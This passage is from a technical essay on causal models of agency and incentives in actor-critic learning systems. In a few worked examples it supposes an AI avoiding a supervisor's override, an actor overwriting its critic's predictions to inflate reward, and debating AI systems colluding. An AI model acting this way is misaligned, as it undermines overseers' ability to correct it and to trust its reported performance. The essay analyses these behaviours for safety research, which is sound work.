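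The earlier example gives the same result. With the critic's table frozen at (0.2, 0.8), swapping the state's probabilities doesn't change the actor's choice. But if the experimenter changes the prediction rule to Y = 1 − Q(A), action 0 scores 0.8 and action 1 scores 0.2, so the actor switches to action 0.

The actor's choice doesn't respond to the state's probabilities only while the critic's table is frozen. If the critic can relearn after the swap, the actor's choice changes too. Kenton and colleagues describe this as an indirect effect, from S̃ through Q̃ to Ã. An experimenter who retrained the whole pair after each change would see the actor respond to the state's probabilities and might mistakenly draw a direct edge from S̃ to Ã. Leave-one-out discovery avoids this mistake by holding the critic's table fixed.

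### What the critic responds to

The critic's table responds to all five of the other rules. Every other variable has a directed path to W, and knowing Q doesn't block any of these paths. Suppose, for example, that the actor always takes action 1, for which the accurate entry is 0.8.

- If the state's probabilities swap, the best entry becomes 0.2.
- If state 0 earns the reward instead of state 1, the best entry is also 0.2.
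- If the prediction becomes 1 − Q(A), the critic has to store 0.2 in order to predict 0.8.
- If the critic's score becomes −|R − Y|, the average error of a prediction q is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the best entry rises to 1.

The remaining influence is that of the actor's policy on the critic's table. Only the entry for the action taken affects the critic's score, so the critic's tie-breaking rule sets the other entry, say to 0.5. If the actor always takes action 1, the table is (0.5, 0.8). If it always takes action 0, the table is (0.2, 0.5). Each component's rule therefore influences the other's, and the two edges form a loop. Jørgensen and colleagues' always-accurate critic does not produce this loop.

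| Rule that changes | Actor's policy Ã | Critic's table Q̃ |
|---|---|---|
| S̃, how the action affects the state | no response | responds |
| R̃, which state earns reward | no response | responds |
| Ỹ, how the table gives a prediction | responds (terminal) | responds |
| W̃, how the prediction earns a score | no response | responds (terminal) |
| Q̃, the critic's table | responds | – |
| Ã, the actor's policy | – | responds |

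No edges run into the other four rules, because imposing a new policy or table doesn't change how the environment works or how the scores are calculated. The result matches what Kenton and colleagues discuss: an edge from S̃ to Q̃, no edge from S̃ to Ã, and the two terminal edges.

### From two terminal edges to two agents

The edge from Ỹ to Ã is terminal because the actor still responds to the rule for Y when Y has no effect on W, and stops responding when its action affects nothing. The edge from W̃ to Q̃ is also terminal, because W has no effects to cut off and the critic stops responding to the rule for W when its table doesn't affect the prediction.

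The critic's response to S̃ is not terminal because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, it disappears when the reward no longer depends on the state. The critic's response to R̃ also disappears when its score no longer depends on the reward.

The number of agents depends on whether the edge from Ỹ to Q̃ is terminal. If it were, Ỹ would have terminal edges to both policies, and Algorithm 2 would assign both decisions to one agent. The experimenter can test the edge by giving the critic a random score that doesn't depend on its prediction. Predicting well then no longer improves the score, so the critic has no incentive to respond to a change in the rule for Y. The edge is therefore not terminal, and the algorithm finds two agents, an actor whose goal is the prediction itself and a critic that predicts only to get a good score.

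Algorithm 2 therefore labels A as a decision with utility Y, and Q as a decision with utility W. No chain of terminal edges connects the two pairs, so the algorithm assigns them to different agents. It labels S and R as chance variables.

The critic counts as an agent under the causal definition, even though it only predicts, because its table adapts to the consequences of its predictions and the definition requires nothing more. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) treat a university's grade-prediction model the same way, with the predicted grade as the decision and accuracy as the utility.

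The result also depends on the actor learning only from the critic. If the actor also learned from the reward, it could respond to a change in R̃ even with the table frozen, and the test would find an edge that is missing here.

### A system with two decisions and one agent

Two decisions can belong to the same agent. In the modified-action decision problem described earlier, a human can override either of a system's two actions. The graph has separate variables for the actions the system selects (D₁ and D₂) and the actions that take place (X₁ and X₂).

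Suppose a delivery cart chooses between a short road and a long road, and later turns left or right at a junction. It sees where it is before choosing which way to turn. The customer lives on the right. A delivery is worth 10 by the short road and 6 by the long road, and failing to arrive is worth nothing. A supervisor sometimes overrides the choice of the short road and sends the cart back to the depot, but never overrides any other choice.

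If the supervisor overrides the first action 10% of the time, the short road is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and the cart should take it. At 50%, the short road is worth only 5 and the long road is better. So there is an edge from the rule for overriding the first action, X̃₁, to the policy for that action, D̃₁. This edge isn't terminal, because the cart would have no reason to adapt to the override rate if the road had no effect on where the cart ended up.

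The terminal edges come from the rule for the utility. The cart would take the long road if it became worth 12, and would turn left at the junction if the customer moved to the left. Both policies respond to the same utility for its own sake, so Algorithm 2 assigns both decisions to one agent. In the actor-critic system, by contrast, the two decisions don't share a utility.

The cart and the actor-critic system also differ in how the policies within each affect one another. How the cart behaves at the junction affects which road is worth taking. But since the cart can see where it is, its best turn doesn't depend on how it usually picks a road. The influence runs only one way, so the cart has sufficient recall. The actor and the critic influence each other, so a single agent that made both of their decisions would lack sufficient recall.

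The cart example also shows why these edges are useful for safety. By taking the long road, the cart avoids an intervention that its supervisor might have good reason to make. A program that chose its road as though nobody would ever intervene would take the short road at either override rate. The edge from X̃₁ to D̃₁ would be missing, but the test would still find one agent because the cart would still respond to changes in the value of a delivery.

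Langlois and Everitt's original diagram shows the policy as a decision, with an arrow from the override to the policy. A reader could take this to mean that the system sees the override before acting. Kenton and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by putting the policy among the mechanisms. The cart can't tell whether the supervisor will intervene in a particular run, but its policy can adapt to how often the supervisor intervenes.

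### Instrumental control incentives

After identifying the agents, a modeller usually works out what they have reason to influence. For this purpose, Everitt, Carey and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable if it can affect its utility by influencing that variable.

The definition compares two expected utilities. Suppose an agent follows an optimal policy, and let d be some alternative decision. Write X_d for the value that a variable X would have taken under d. Write U(X_d) for the utility the agent would get if X took that value while everything else followed from its actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if

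E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, given what the agent observes when it decides.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that shows a user either political or apolitical posts. Political posts leave the user agitated, and apolitical posts leave the user calm. An agitated user clicks on a political post with probability 0.6, and a calm user with probability 0.4. Either user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.3. The best policy is to show political posts, which gives an expected utility of 0.6. If the system still showed political posts but the user had the state of mind that apolitical posts would have produced, the expected utility would fall to 0.4. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind.

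If calm users clicked on political posts just as often as agitated ones, the system would still show political posts and users would still become agitated. But replacing their agitation with calm would not change the clicks, so the system would have no instrumental control incentive. The concept excludes such side effects, even when every optimal policy produces them.

It also excludes outcomes that the agent cannot bring about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) developed an earlier version to correct an older concept that lacked this restriction. Under that concept, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if none of its moves could cause this.

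Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone is enough to check for the incentive. A graph with one decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from D through X to a utility. If no path leads from D to X, the alternative decision leaves X unchanged, and if no path leads from X to a utility, changing X does not affect the agent's utility, so in either case there is no incentive. If the full path exists, we can choose equations that copy the decision along it to the utility, and the incentive then exists.

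This makes the criterion more informative when the answer is no, because a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that some equations consistent with the graph would produce the incentive, not how strong it would be.

### Christiano's objection

Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the reliability of this method in a private communication in 2019. His objection concerns the earlier, plausible-looking diagram in which the critic is the only agent. In that diagram, Q is the decision, W is the utility, and the actor's choice A is a chance variable. The only directed path from Q to W runs through Y. Neither the state S nor the reward R is on that path, so the criterion implies that the system has no incentive to influence either.

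In practice, the trained pair steers towards both state 1 and the reward. The causal arrows in Christiano's diagram are all correct, but it represents the actor's policy as a fixed part of the environment, when the policy depends on the critic's table. Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting a game graph is that the mechanisms of non-decision variables have no incoming edges. The diagram fails this condition because it makes A a chance variable, and A's mechanism Ã has incoming edges from Q̃ and Ỹ. The experiments reveal both edges, so Algorithm 2 labels A a decision and never produces the misleading diagram.

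A modeller might try to repair the diagram by adding an arrow from Q to A. This creates a path from the table through the action, the state and the reward to the critic's score, so the criterion now admits an incentive on both S and R. However, the incentive is to make the reward predictable rather than to obtain it. In the earlier case where action 0 never leads to state 1, the actor takes action 1 under the accurate table (0, 0.8), and the critic's average squared error is 0.16. Under the table (0.01, 0), the actor takes action 0 and the error is 0.0001, so a critic that could account for the actor's response when choosing its table would do better by steering the actor away from the reward.

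The same problem arises if the modeller keeps the actor and leaves out the critic. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, credits Christiano with an example based on a Q-learner, a program that learns to predict the reward from each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. The future state satisfies the criterion if we model the whole program as one agent that maximises reward, but not if we model the agent as only the function that picks the action with the highest prediction. The prediction depends only on the present state and the action, so the effect on the future state looks like a side effect. The program is physically the same in both descriptions, and Carey notes that any harmful influence on the future state may still be finely tuned to the program's objective.

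Carey has a separate concept for side effects, the impact incentive, which does apply to the future state in the second description. An impact incentive exists when every optimal policy changes a variable by more than some threshold, compared with a chosen baseline policy. A reviewer who checked for one would notice the influence on the state. But a by-product that has nothing to do with reward can also meet this definition, so an impact incentive can't show that the program is steering towards anything.

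### Why two agents don't supply the missing incentive

Identifying both agents doesn't solve the problem, because neither has the incentive the pair appears to have. The actor's only path to its utility is A → Y, and the critic's is Q → Y → W. If we apply the criterion to each agent separately, the actor can have an incentive to control the prediction, and the critic can have one to control the prediction and its own score, but neither can have an incentive to control the state or the reward. Carey likewise observes that adding the critic to the Q-learner diagram as a second agent doesn't change which variables satisfy the criterion.

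The advantage of the two-agent graph is that it gives a reviewer no basis for false reassurance. Everitt and colleagues proved their criterion for a single agent making a single decision, so a reviewer who knows that there are two agents cannot use it to conclude that the system leaves the state alone.

One possible extension looks for a path from any agent's decision to any agent's utility. This would pick out S and R, because both lie on the path from A to W. But W measures the accuracy of the critic's predictions, so the extension would identify the wrong goal. It would also find incentives where there are none. The manufacturer in the earlier example, for instance, would appear to have an incentive to satisfy the customer, even though its income from the sale doesn't depend on quality.

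The mechanised causal graph gives better evidence. It contains a path from S̃ through Q̃ to Ã, so the actor's policy adapts, through the critic, to how actions affect the state. Kenton and colleagues treated a similar path in their recommender example as a sign of goal-directed influence on the user's opinions. By that standard, the actor-critic system influences the state in a goal-directed way. But the path doesn't show which outcome this influence serves, and the only utilities in the graph are Y and W.

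### The search for a multi-agent incentive concept

Kenton and colleagues concluded that systems like this need a new incentive concept for several agents that captures how the actor and critic jointly influence the state and the reward. Hammond and colleagues also saw this as an important next step, because many proposals for safe AI involve more than one agent. They hoped causal games would provide the basis for it.

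Carey has since extended the definitions to one agent that makes several decisions. Carey fixes the policies for all but one decision, then checks whether the remaining decision has the incentive. In Carey's example, an agent sets the two digits of a combination lock that opens at 9-9. If the first digit is 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because setting it correctly opens the lock. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so there is no incentive. The incentive therefore exists under every optimal policy but not under every possible policy, and Carey defines separate versions of the concept for such cases.

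Applying this method to the actor-critic system produces Christiano's diagram again, because fixing the actor's policy turns A into a chance variable and leaves the critic as the only agent. The method works for the lock because both digits serve the same utility, so an analysis of either digit includes the whole system's goal.

Carey leaves the case of several agents to future work, but expects that a multi-agent criterion could rule out more incentives than the existing one, because assuming that the other agents play a Nash equilibrium limits how they can behave. Carey also expects that it could reveal incentives that the existing criterion rules out, because agents who respond to each other's policies can have influence along routes that the causal graph doesn't show. The actor-critic system has such a route, since the critic's table shapes the actor's policy even though the graph has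 no arrow from Q to A.

Since then, no one appears to have published a general incentive concept for several agents. Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) agree that, under the single-agent criterion, neither component has an incentive to influence the state. They resolve the puzzle by proving that a simpler model, with one agent whose utility is the reward, also validly describes the system, rather than by introducing a new kind of incentive. In that model, the state lies on the path from the action to the reward, so the existing criterion gives the expected answer.

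## When can the actor and critic be treated as one agent?

The two-agent graph represents the causal structure correctly, but it doesn't explain why the actor and critic together pursue reward when neither has reward as its utility. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler graph without the critic, in which a single agent chooses the action A and has the reward R as its utility. They described this graph as accurate but less detailed, and noted that it gives the expected incentives. They did not prove that it fits the system, but Jørgensen and colleagues later did.

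On one account, a group of any kind is a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Many philosophers also require further conditions, such as intentions that the members share, but these are hard to apply to an actor and a critic.

### Agents relative to a rule and a utility

Under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, a mechanism is an agent relative to a rationality relation and a utility function if it responds to the other mechanisms in a way the relation permits, whatever those mechanisms are. The relation is usually best response.

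This condition is demanding because it must hold "whatever the other mechanisms are". In the full actor-critic model, the actor is an agent relative to best response and the predicted reward Y, because it always takes the action with the larger entry in the critic's table. It isn't an agent relative to best response and the reward R, because with the false table (0.9, 0.1) it takes the action that brings less reward, and a single failure violates the condition.

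With a constant utility, even S̃, the fixed rule for the state, is an agent. This description yields no predictions, so none can be false. Jørgensen and colleagues relate the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour and usually find that many functions fit. A non-trivial agent must therefore also behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. S̃ doesn't, because the state responds to the action in the same way whatever the actor and critic do.

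### Abstraction between models with agents

Scientists often replace many variables with a few. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) gives the example of a climate model in which one variable stands for many more detailed ones. Grouping variables this way makes sense only if they work alike under the interventions the modeller wants to study. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) develops the general theory. Roughly, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result should give the same answer as simplifying the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model.

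Jørgensen and colleagues extend this idea to mechanised models, where an intervention can change a rule and agents can adapt to the change. A translation from the detailed model to the simple one has three parts:

- The alignment matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model. No detailed variable has two matches, but some may have none.
- The value mappings convert the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones.
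- The intervention mappings convert changes to the detailed rules into changes to the simple rules. They don't have to cover every change.

The simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if both models have the same set of possible outcomes, both when nothing is changed and under every change that the mappings cover. An outcome is a probability distribution over the object-level variables, and each way of satisfying all the rules at once gives one outcome. A game with two equilibria can therefore have two outcomes, and the simple model must reproduce both.

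In a strong mechanised abstraction, every setting of the rules in the simple model also corresponds to a change that is possible in the detailed model. Without this condition, an agent in the simple model could appear to adapt to circumstances nobody could create in the real system.

### One agent that maximises reward

Proposition 17 in the paper by Jørgensen and colleagues states that the one-agent model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the actor-critic system, and that its agent gives best responses with reward as its utility. The one-agent model keeps the action, the state, the reward and their rules unchanged, and drops the critic's table, the predicted reward and the critic's score.

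The proof is mostly substitution. As before, sₐ is the probability that action a leads to state 1, and r₀ and r₁ are the probabilities of reward in the two states. The agent in the simple model takes action 1 if

r₀(1 − s₀) + r₁s₀ ≤ r₀(1 − s₁) + r₁s₁

and action 0 otherwise. The left side is the expected reward from action 0, and the right side is the expected reward from action 1. In the detailed model, an accurate critic stores these same two numbers in its table, and the actor compares them. Putting the critic's equation into the actor's gives the policy of the simple model, with ties going to action 1 in both.

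Suppose we swap the rewards of the two states, so that state 0 always earns reward and state 1 never does. The critic's entry for action 0 becomes 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, and its entry for action 1 becomes 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2. These entries were previously 0.2 and 0.8, so the action changes from 1 to 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same switch, and the two models also agree under other changes.

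| Change | Critic's table | Action in both models | Runs with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 80% |
| Swap the state's probabilities | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 80% |
| Swap the rewards of the two states | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 80% |
| Make both swaps | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 80% |
| Reward state 0 half the time | (0.6, 0.9) | 1 | 90% |
| Impose action 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 20% |

Swapping the rewards also shows that the pair isn't pursuing state 1 for its own sake, because if it were, it would keep taking action 1 after the swap.

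The actor on its own did not count as an agent with reward as its utility because it would follow a false table. The simple model has no table, so this can't happen there. In all the remaining settings the critic is accurate, and following its predictions is the same as maximising reward.

The simple model also has an instrumental control incentive on the state, which was missing from the two-agent graph. The agent takes action 1 and expects a reward of 0.8. If it still took action 1 but the state were the one that action 0 would have produced, the expected reward would be 0.2. The incentive exists because these two expected rewards differ.

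### When the parts can't adapt

Safety reviewers may want to rule out a collective agent, and Proposition 16 gives conditions under which they can. Suppose that a variable in the simple model stands for a group of variables in the detailed model, and that the rules of this group never respond to changes in any other rule. If the simple model is also a strong mechanised abstraction, and the translation loses no information about the variable's direct causes, then the variable can't be a non-trivial agent.

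The proof compares any two settings of the other rules in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting corresponds to some change to the detailed model. The group's rules are the same in both cases, so the group responds to its inputs in the same way. The simple model has to match the detailed one, so the variable that represents the group also behaves the same in both settings. The variable therefore isn't a non-trivial agent, which would behave differently in at least two settings.

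A thermostat shows why the translation must not lose information. Suppose it turns on the heating on days below 18°C, and a simple model records only whether the day is "cool", meaning below 20°C. A mild year has 100 cool days, 20 of them below 18°C, so the heating is on for 20% of cool days. A harsh year has 200 cool days, 120 of them below 18°C, so the heating is on for 60% of cool days. In the simple model, the policy appears to change with the climate, even though the thermostat follows the same rule in both years.

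Proposition 16 applies to the actor-critic system if someone freezes the actor so that it always takes action 1. It doesn't apply if only the critic is frozen, because the actor would still respond to an edited table. But with the table fixed at (0.2, 0.8), the pair wouldn't respond to any change in the state or the reward. The proposition can therefore rule out a collective agent, but a system that doesn't meet its condition doesn't necessarily contain one.

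Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help check AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method depends on the debaters not colluding. But this proposition would not cover debaters that learn from each other's behaviour, because their rules adapt.

### Changing the critic

Proposition 17 has several limits that Jørgensen and colleagues don't discuss but that follow from their definitions and equations. For example, it doesn't cover tampering with the critic. If someone replaces the critic's accurate table with (0.9, 0.1), the actor takes action 0, but a reward-maximiser in the same environment would take action 1. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the intervention mappings cover only the rules for the action, the state and the reward.

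Modellers often exclude interventions that a simple model can't handle. *Abstracting Causal Models* describes a detailed model that includes an object's mass and a simple model that tracks the object's energy. The simple model is a valid abstraction once the modeller excludes interventions that set the mass directly. Whether an exclusion is acceptable depends on the model's purpose. In a safety review, interference with the critic may be one of the main things to study.

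We could try to extend the translation by treating the false table as an outside force that imposes action 0 on the single agent. The simple model would then correctly predict action 0 and a 20% chance of reward, but it would represent the tampering as someone overriding the agent. The two-agent model correctly represents the actor as still choosing the action with the highest predicted reward.

The difference is more serious if the actor can alter the critic. Suppose we add a third action that never brings reward but overwrites its own entry in the table with 1 during the run. The actor's utility is the prediction, so its best response is to take the third action and score 1 instead of 0.8, whereas a reward-maximiser would never take it. The one-agent model would be wrong even without outside interference. The original system does not have this problem because its graph has no arrow from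 A to Q.

The result also depends on how the critic is scored. The formal model allows only squared error. Under absolute error, where the score is −|R − Y|, the best prediction is 1 for any action that brings reward more than half the time. Suppose action 0 brings reward in 80% of runs and action 1 in 60%. The critic's entries for both actions are then 1, and the tie goes to action 1. The pair gets reward in 60% of runs, but a reward-maximiser would take action 0 and get it in 80%.

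### An untested wrong prediction

The proof also assumes that the critic is accurate about every action. A critic that only gives a best response allows the bad equilibrium from the introduction, in which the table is (0.2, 0.1) and the actor always takes action 0.

The abstraction fails because of this equilibrium. If we require the critic to give a best response, instead of using Jørgensen and colleagues' equation for it, the detailed model has two possible outcomes in the original environment. Either the actor takes action 1 and reward comes in 80% of runs, or it takes action 0 and reward comes in 20%. The one-agent model has only the first outcome, so the two models don't match even when nobody intervenes.

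The size of the problem depends on how we treat the untested entry. Hammond and colleagues let a rationality relation return every best response, so the untested entry can be any number and both outcomes are possible. Jørgensen and colleagues require a function that picks one response in each setting. If the critic doesn't learn the untested entry, such a function could set it to a default value t, and the result in the original environment would then depend on t.

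| Default entry t | Stable combinations of table and action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | (t, 0.8) with action 1, and (0.2, t) with action 0 |
| From 0.2 to 0.8 | (t, 0.8) with action 1 |
| Above 0.8 | None |

With a default of 0.9, the actor and critic never reach an equilibrium. When the actor takes action 1, the critic's table is (0.9, 0.8), so the actor switches to action 0. When it takes action 0, the table is (0.2, 0.9), so it switches back to action 1. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe equilibria and can't represent cycles like this, which occur when several systems learn at once.

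A default of 0.5 gives the right answer in the original environment, but the abstraction has to hold in every environment the experimenter can create. Suppose action 0 brings reward in 60% of runs and action 1 in 90%. The table (0.6, 0.5) with action 0 is now stable, so the actor and critic can again get stuck on the worse action. No default avoids this problem in every environment. For any default below 1, there are environments in which both actions are rewarded more often than the default predicts, and the actor can then settle on either. With a default of 1, the untested action looks better than any action that sometimes fails.

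In game theory, a self-confirming equilibrium is one in which each player gives a best response to beliefs that the feedback from equilibrium play doesn't contradict. Such a situation can persist because nobody tests a false belief. Battigalli (1987) and Fudenberg and Levine (1993) introduced the idea independently, according to Formenti's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026).

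We could also treat the pair as one agent by regarding the critic's table as the agent's beliefs, and permitting any action that is best according to beliefs that experience hasn't contradicted. This standard is too weak to be useful here. The pair that always takes action 0 would count as a reward-seeking agent with a false belief about action 1. Whichever action the agent takes, it may believe that the other one never brings reward, and it will never find out otherwise. The standard therefore permits both actions in every environment, so calling the pair an agent predicts no more than it would with a constant utility.

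Better feedback removes the difficulty. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibria in a version of the theory where players also worry that their models are wrong. In the running example, if the critic also observed what the other action would have earned, it would learn the table (0.2, 0.8), and the actor would switch to action 1.

Exploration has a similar effect. Suppose the actor flips a coin to choose its action in 10% of runs. The critic then has to predict the reward for both actions well, so its best table is (0.2, 0.8), and the actor takes action 1 in the other 90% of runs. Overall, it takes action 1 in 95% of runs and gets the reward in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of them. A pure reward-maximiser would get 80%, so the two match exactly only if we compare them after exploration stops or make the single agent explore too. Game theorists use a related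 idea, trembling-hand perfection, to discard equilibria that depend on players never making mistakes. Hammond and colleagues note that a rationality relation can express trembling-hand perfection.

### An actor that moves first

The bad equilibrium also disappears if the actor has first-mover rationality and accounts for how the critic will respond. The actor then needs what Jørgensen and colleagues call a belief model, which specifies which other mechanisms are agents and what their utilities are.

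Suppose the actor moves first and knows that the critic wants to predict accurately. The critic will learn to predict 0.2 if the actor settles on action 0 and 0.8 if it settles on action 1, so the actor chooses action 1, even if the table currently reads (0.2, 0.1). The same reasoning works for any state and reward probabilities. If the actor moves first and tie-breaking matches, the one-agent model is valid again, even if the critic is inaccurate about untested actions.

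Some researchers have built actors that learn in roughly this way. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) treats the actor and critic as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses while anticipating a follower's best response. One example has a single step and a continuous action θ between −1 and 1. The reward is −θ²/5, so the best action is 0. The critic predicts a reward of wθ and adjusts the number w to fit only the action that the actor currently takes.

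If each player jumps to its best response, they never settle. When θ is 1, the reward is −0.2, so the critic sets w to −0.2. The prediction −0.2θ is highest at θ = −1, so the actor moves there. The reward is still −0.2, but the critic now sets w to 0.2 to predict it, which sends the actor back to 1. In practice, each player usually takes small steps that improve its own objective. Zheng and colleagues found that the pair then circled on its way to the best action, and that the circling disappeared when one player anticipated the other.

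An actor that leads can work out that the critic will choose w = −θ/5. The predicted reward is then (−θ/5) × θ = −θ²/5, which is the true reward. Because the actor anticipates the critic's choice, its effective objective is the true reward. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (2021) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, a leading actor adjusts its policy in the direction that increases total reward fastest.

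The choice of leader matters, because a critic that led could steer the actor towards predictable outcomes instead of reward. Zheng and colleagues tried both the actor and the critic as leader on simulated control tasks and found that their methods did at least as well as the standard ones, and often much better. But most actor-critic algorithms have no leader. Each component improves its own objective while treating the other as fixed, so a leader's rationality can't explain why these systems pursue reward. Their success depends on the critic learning enough about the actions the actor might take.

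### Two agents with the same utility

Jørgensen and colleagues introduce first-mover rationality with an example in which two agents already share a goal. Each chooses 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they choose differently. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 for both.

Two separate agents who each best-respond to the other might not make the joint choice that a single agent would. If both choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, because the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The detailed two-agent model therefore has two equilibria, while the one-agent model has only one solution, so the one-agent model isn't a valid abstraction. The bad actor-critic equilibrium breaks the abstraction in the same way, because it is a stable outcome that a single agent would reject.

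If both agents are first movers with accurate beliefs, each reasons that choosing 1 will lead the other to choose 1 as well, so both choose 1. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the one-agent model is then a strong mechanised abstraction. The agents' goals are the same in both cases, so whether they form a collective agent depends on how each one reasons.

The single-agent abstraction can fail when several plans are equally good. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, and both get 1 if they choose different sides and 0 if they choose the same side. A first mover expects the other person to adapt, so either side looks fine. If both expect this and both choose the left, they collide. A single agent controlling both people would never make this mistake. For such payoffs, the abstraction holds only if the two coordinate how they break ties, so first-mover rationality isn't always enough.

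In the assistance game, the causal test (Algorithm 2 of Kenton and colleagues) merges the human and the robot because they share a utility, even if they fail to coordinate. The abstraction test would merge them only if their joint behaviour matched that of a single agent.

### Degrees of collective agency

In the cases so far, the one-agent model either matched the detailed one or didn't, but many groups behave only roughly like a single agent. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* makes the same point about scientific models in general: simple models usually match detailed ones only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues tried to measure how close the match is in a simulation of voting.

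The simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. If country c produces pollution q_c and the world total is Q, a citizen's utility is

a·q_c − b·q_c² − d·Q²

where a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The citizen gains from some pollution at home but loses from too much, and is also harmed by the world total. The researchers intervened by lowering a for individual citizens, as a tax or a publicity campaign might do, and calculated the equilibrium that resulted from the votes.

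In the simple model, each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form, and with its own values A, B and D. Setting the derivative of this utility to zero gives the country's best response:

q_c = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

Only the ratios A/B and D/B matter. The researchers assumed that their interventions changed A/B but not D/B. To estimate D/B for a country, they changed citizens' preferences only in other countries and observed how the country's pollution changed with the world total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict each country's A/B from the changes to citizens' preferences, and tested it on another 500.

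They compared three voting rules. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. In median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn at random decides for the country. The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur without intervention, averaged over the possible dictators where necessary. The errors are averaged over the tests and summed across countries.

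| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, each country is exactly an agent, because the sum of its citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, with A, B and D summed across citizens. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes from the neural network's imperfect learning, not from a failure of collective agency. The median vote has no such formula, but treating each country as an agent still gives fairly accurate predictions.

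When a random dictator decides, the country behaves exactly like an agent in any one vote, because it does what the chosen citizen wants, but its goal changes with each draw. Before any intervention, the ratio a/b can differ by a factor of about 3.4 between two citizens of the same country, while the interventions lower a by less than 30%. The choice of dictator can therefore matter far more than the intervention, and a model that gives each country one fixed goal can't predict the outcome.

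These scores are weaker evidence of agency than they seem, because the country model can reproduce any pollution levels. Given the levels and the estimated values of D/B, we can always set A/B to 2(q_c + (D/B)·Q), and the formula will return those levels. The neural network can learn whatever values of A/B are needed. A country whose pollution followed some mechanical but predictable formula could therefore score as well as one that pursued a goal. The baseline doesn't help to tell them apart, because it doesn't use the interventions.

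A stricter test would fix more of the model in advance. If a country's own citizens don't change, its A/B should stay the same, and its pollution should move along a straight line as the world total changes. A country that left this line would not be an agent of the assumed kind. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the countries stay exactly on the line, and the line yielded the true D/B. For the median vote, there are no true values to compare with, so the evidence that these countries act as agents rests mainly on the accuracy of a very flexible model.

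## Does the number of agents depend on how the system is described?

We can describe the actor-critic system as two agents or as one. We can't use the causal test to choose between these descriptions, because it starts from the experimenter's list of variables. Kenton and colleagues concede that the test's labels make sense only relative to that list. If the list leaves out a utility but includes the variables that directly affect it, the test labels those variables utilities. If it leaves out a decision but includes the variables that the decision directly affects, the test labels those variables decisions.

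In their thermometer example, a designer draws a blueprint B, a factory builds a thermometer T from it, and C records whether the thermometer reads correctly. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the factory followed a different drawing convention, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. With all three variables in the model, the test labels B a decision and C a utility.

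Another modeller might leave out the blueprint. A change of scale still leads to a different thermometer, so the test now labels T a decision and C its utility. If a modeller instead keeps the blueprint and leaves out C, the designer seems to be aiming for a particular kind of thermometer, and the test labels T the utility.

Kenton and colleagues find all three models reasonable. The models are consistent with one another because leaving out a variable changes what the remaining mechanisms represent. In the full model, T̃ represents how the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer, which doesn't depend on the scale. Without the blueprint, T̃ represents which thermometer the factory builds, and that depends on the scale.

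### Leaving out parts of the critic

Every model of the thermometer contains one agent. Leaving out variables can also change the number of agents in the actor-critic system. These results follow from Kenton and colleagues' definition of a terminal edge, though they don't work through these cases. Suppose the actor tries both actions often enough for the critic's table to be accurate.

If we leave out only the critic's score W, the two agents merge. In the full model, the edge from Ỹ to Q̃ wasn't terminal, because the critic stopped responding to Ỹ when the experimenter gave the critic a random score. Without W in the model, the experimenter can't run that check, so the edges from Ỹ and R̃ to Q̃ both count as terminal. Ỹ also has a terminal edge to the actor's policy, so Algorithm 2 assigns both decisions to one agent with R and Y as its utilities. These are the direct causes of W, as the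 general rule predicts. But the labels are misleading, because an agent that maximised the total of R and Y would fill the table with the largest numbers it could, and the critic doesn't do that.

Suppose we leave out both the table and the score but keep the prediction Y. The mechanism Ỹ then covers the whole relation between action and prediction. Swapping the rewards of the two states swaps the two predictions, so Ỹ adapts to the rule for the reward.

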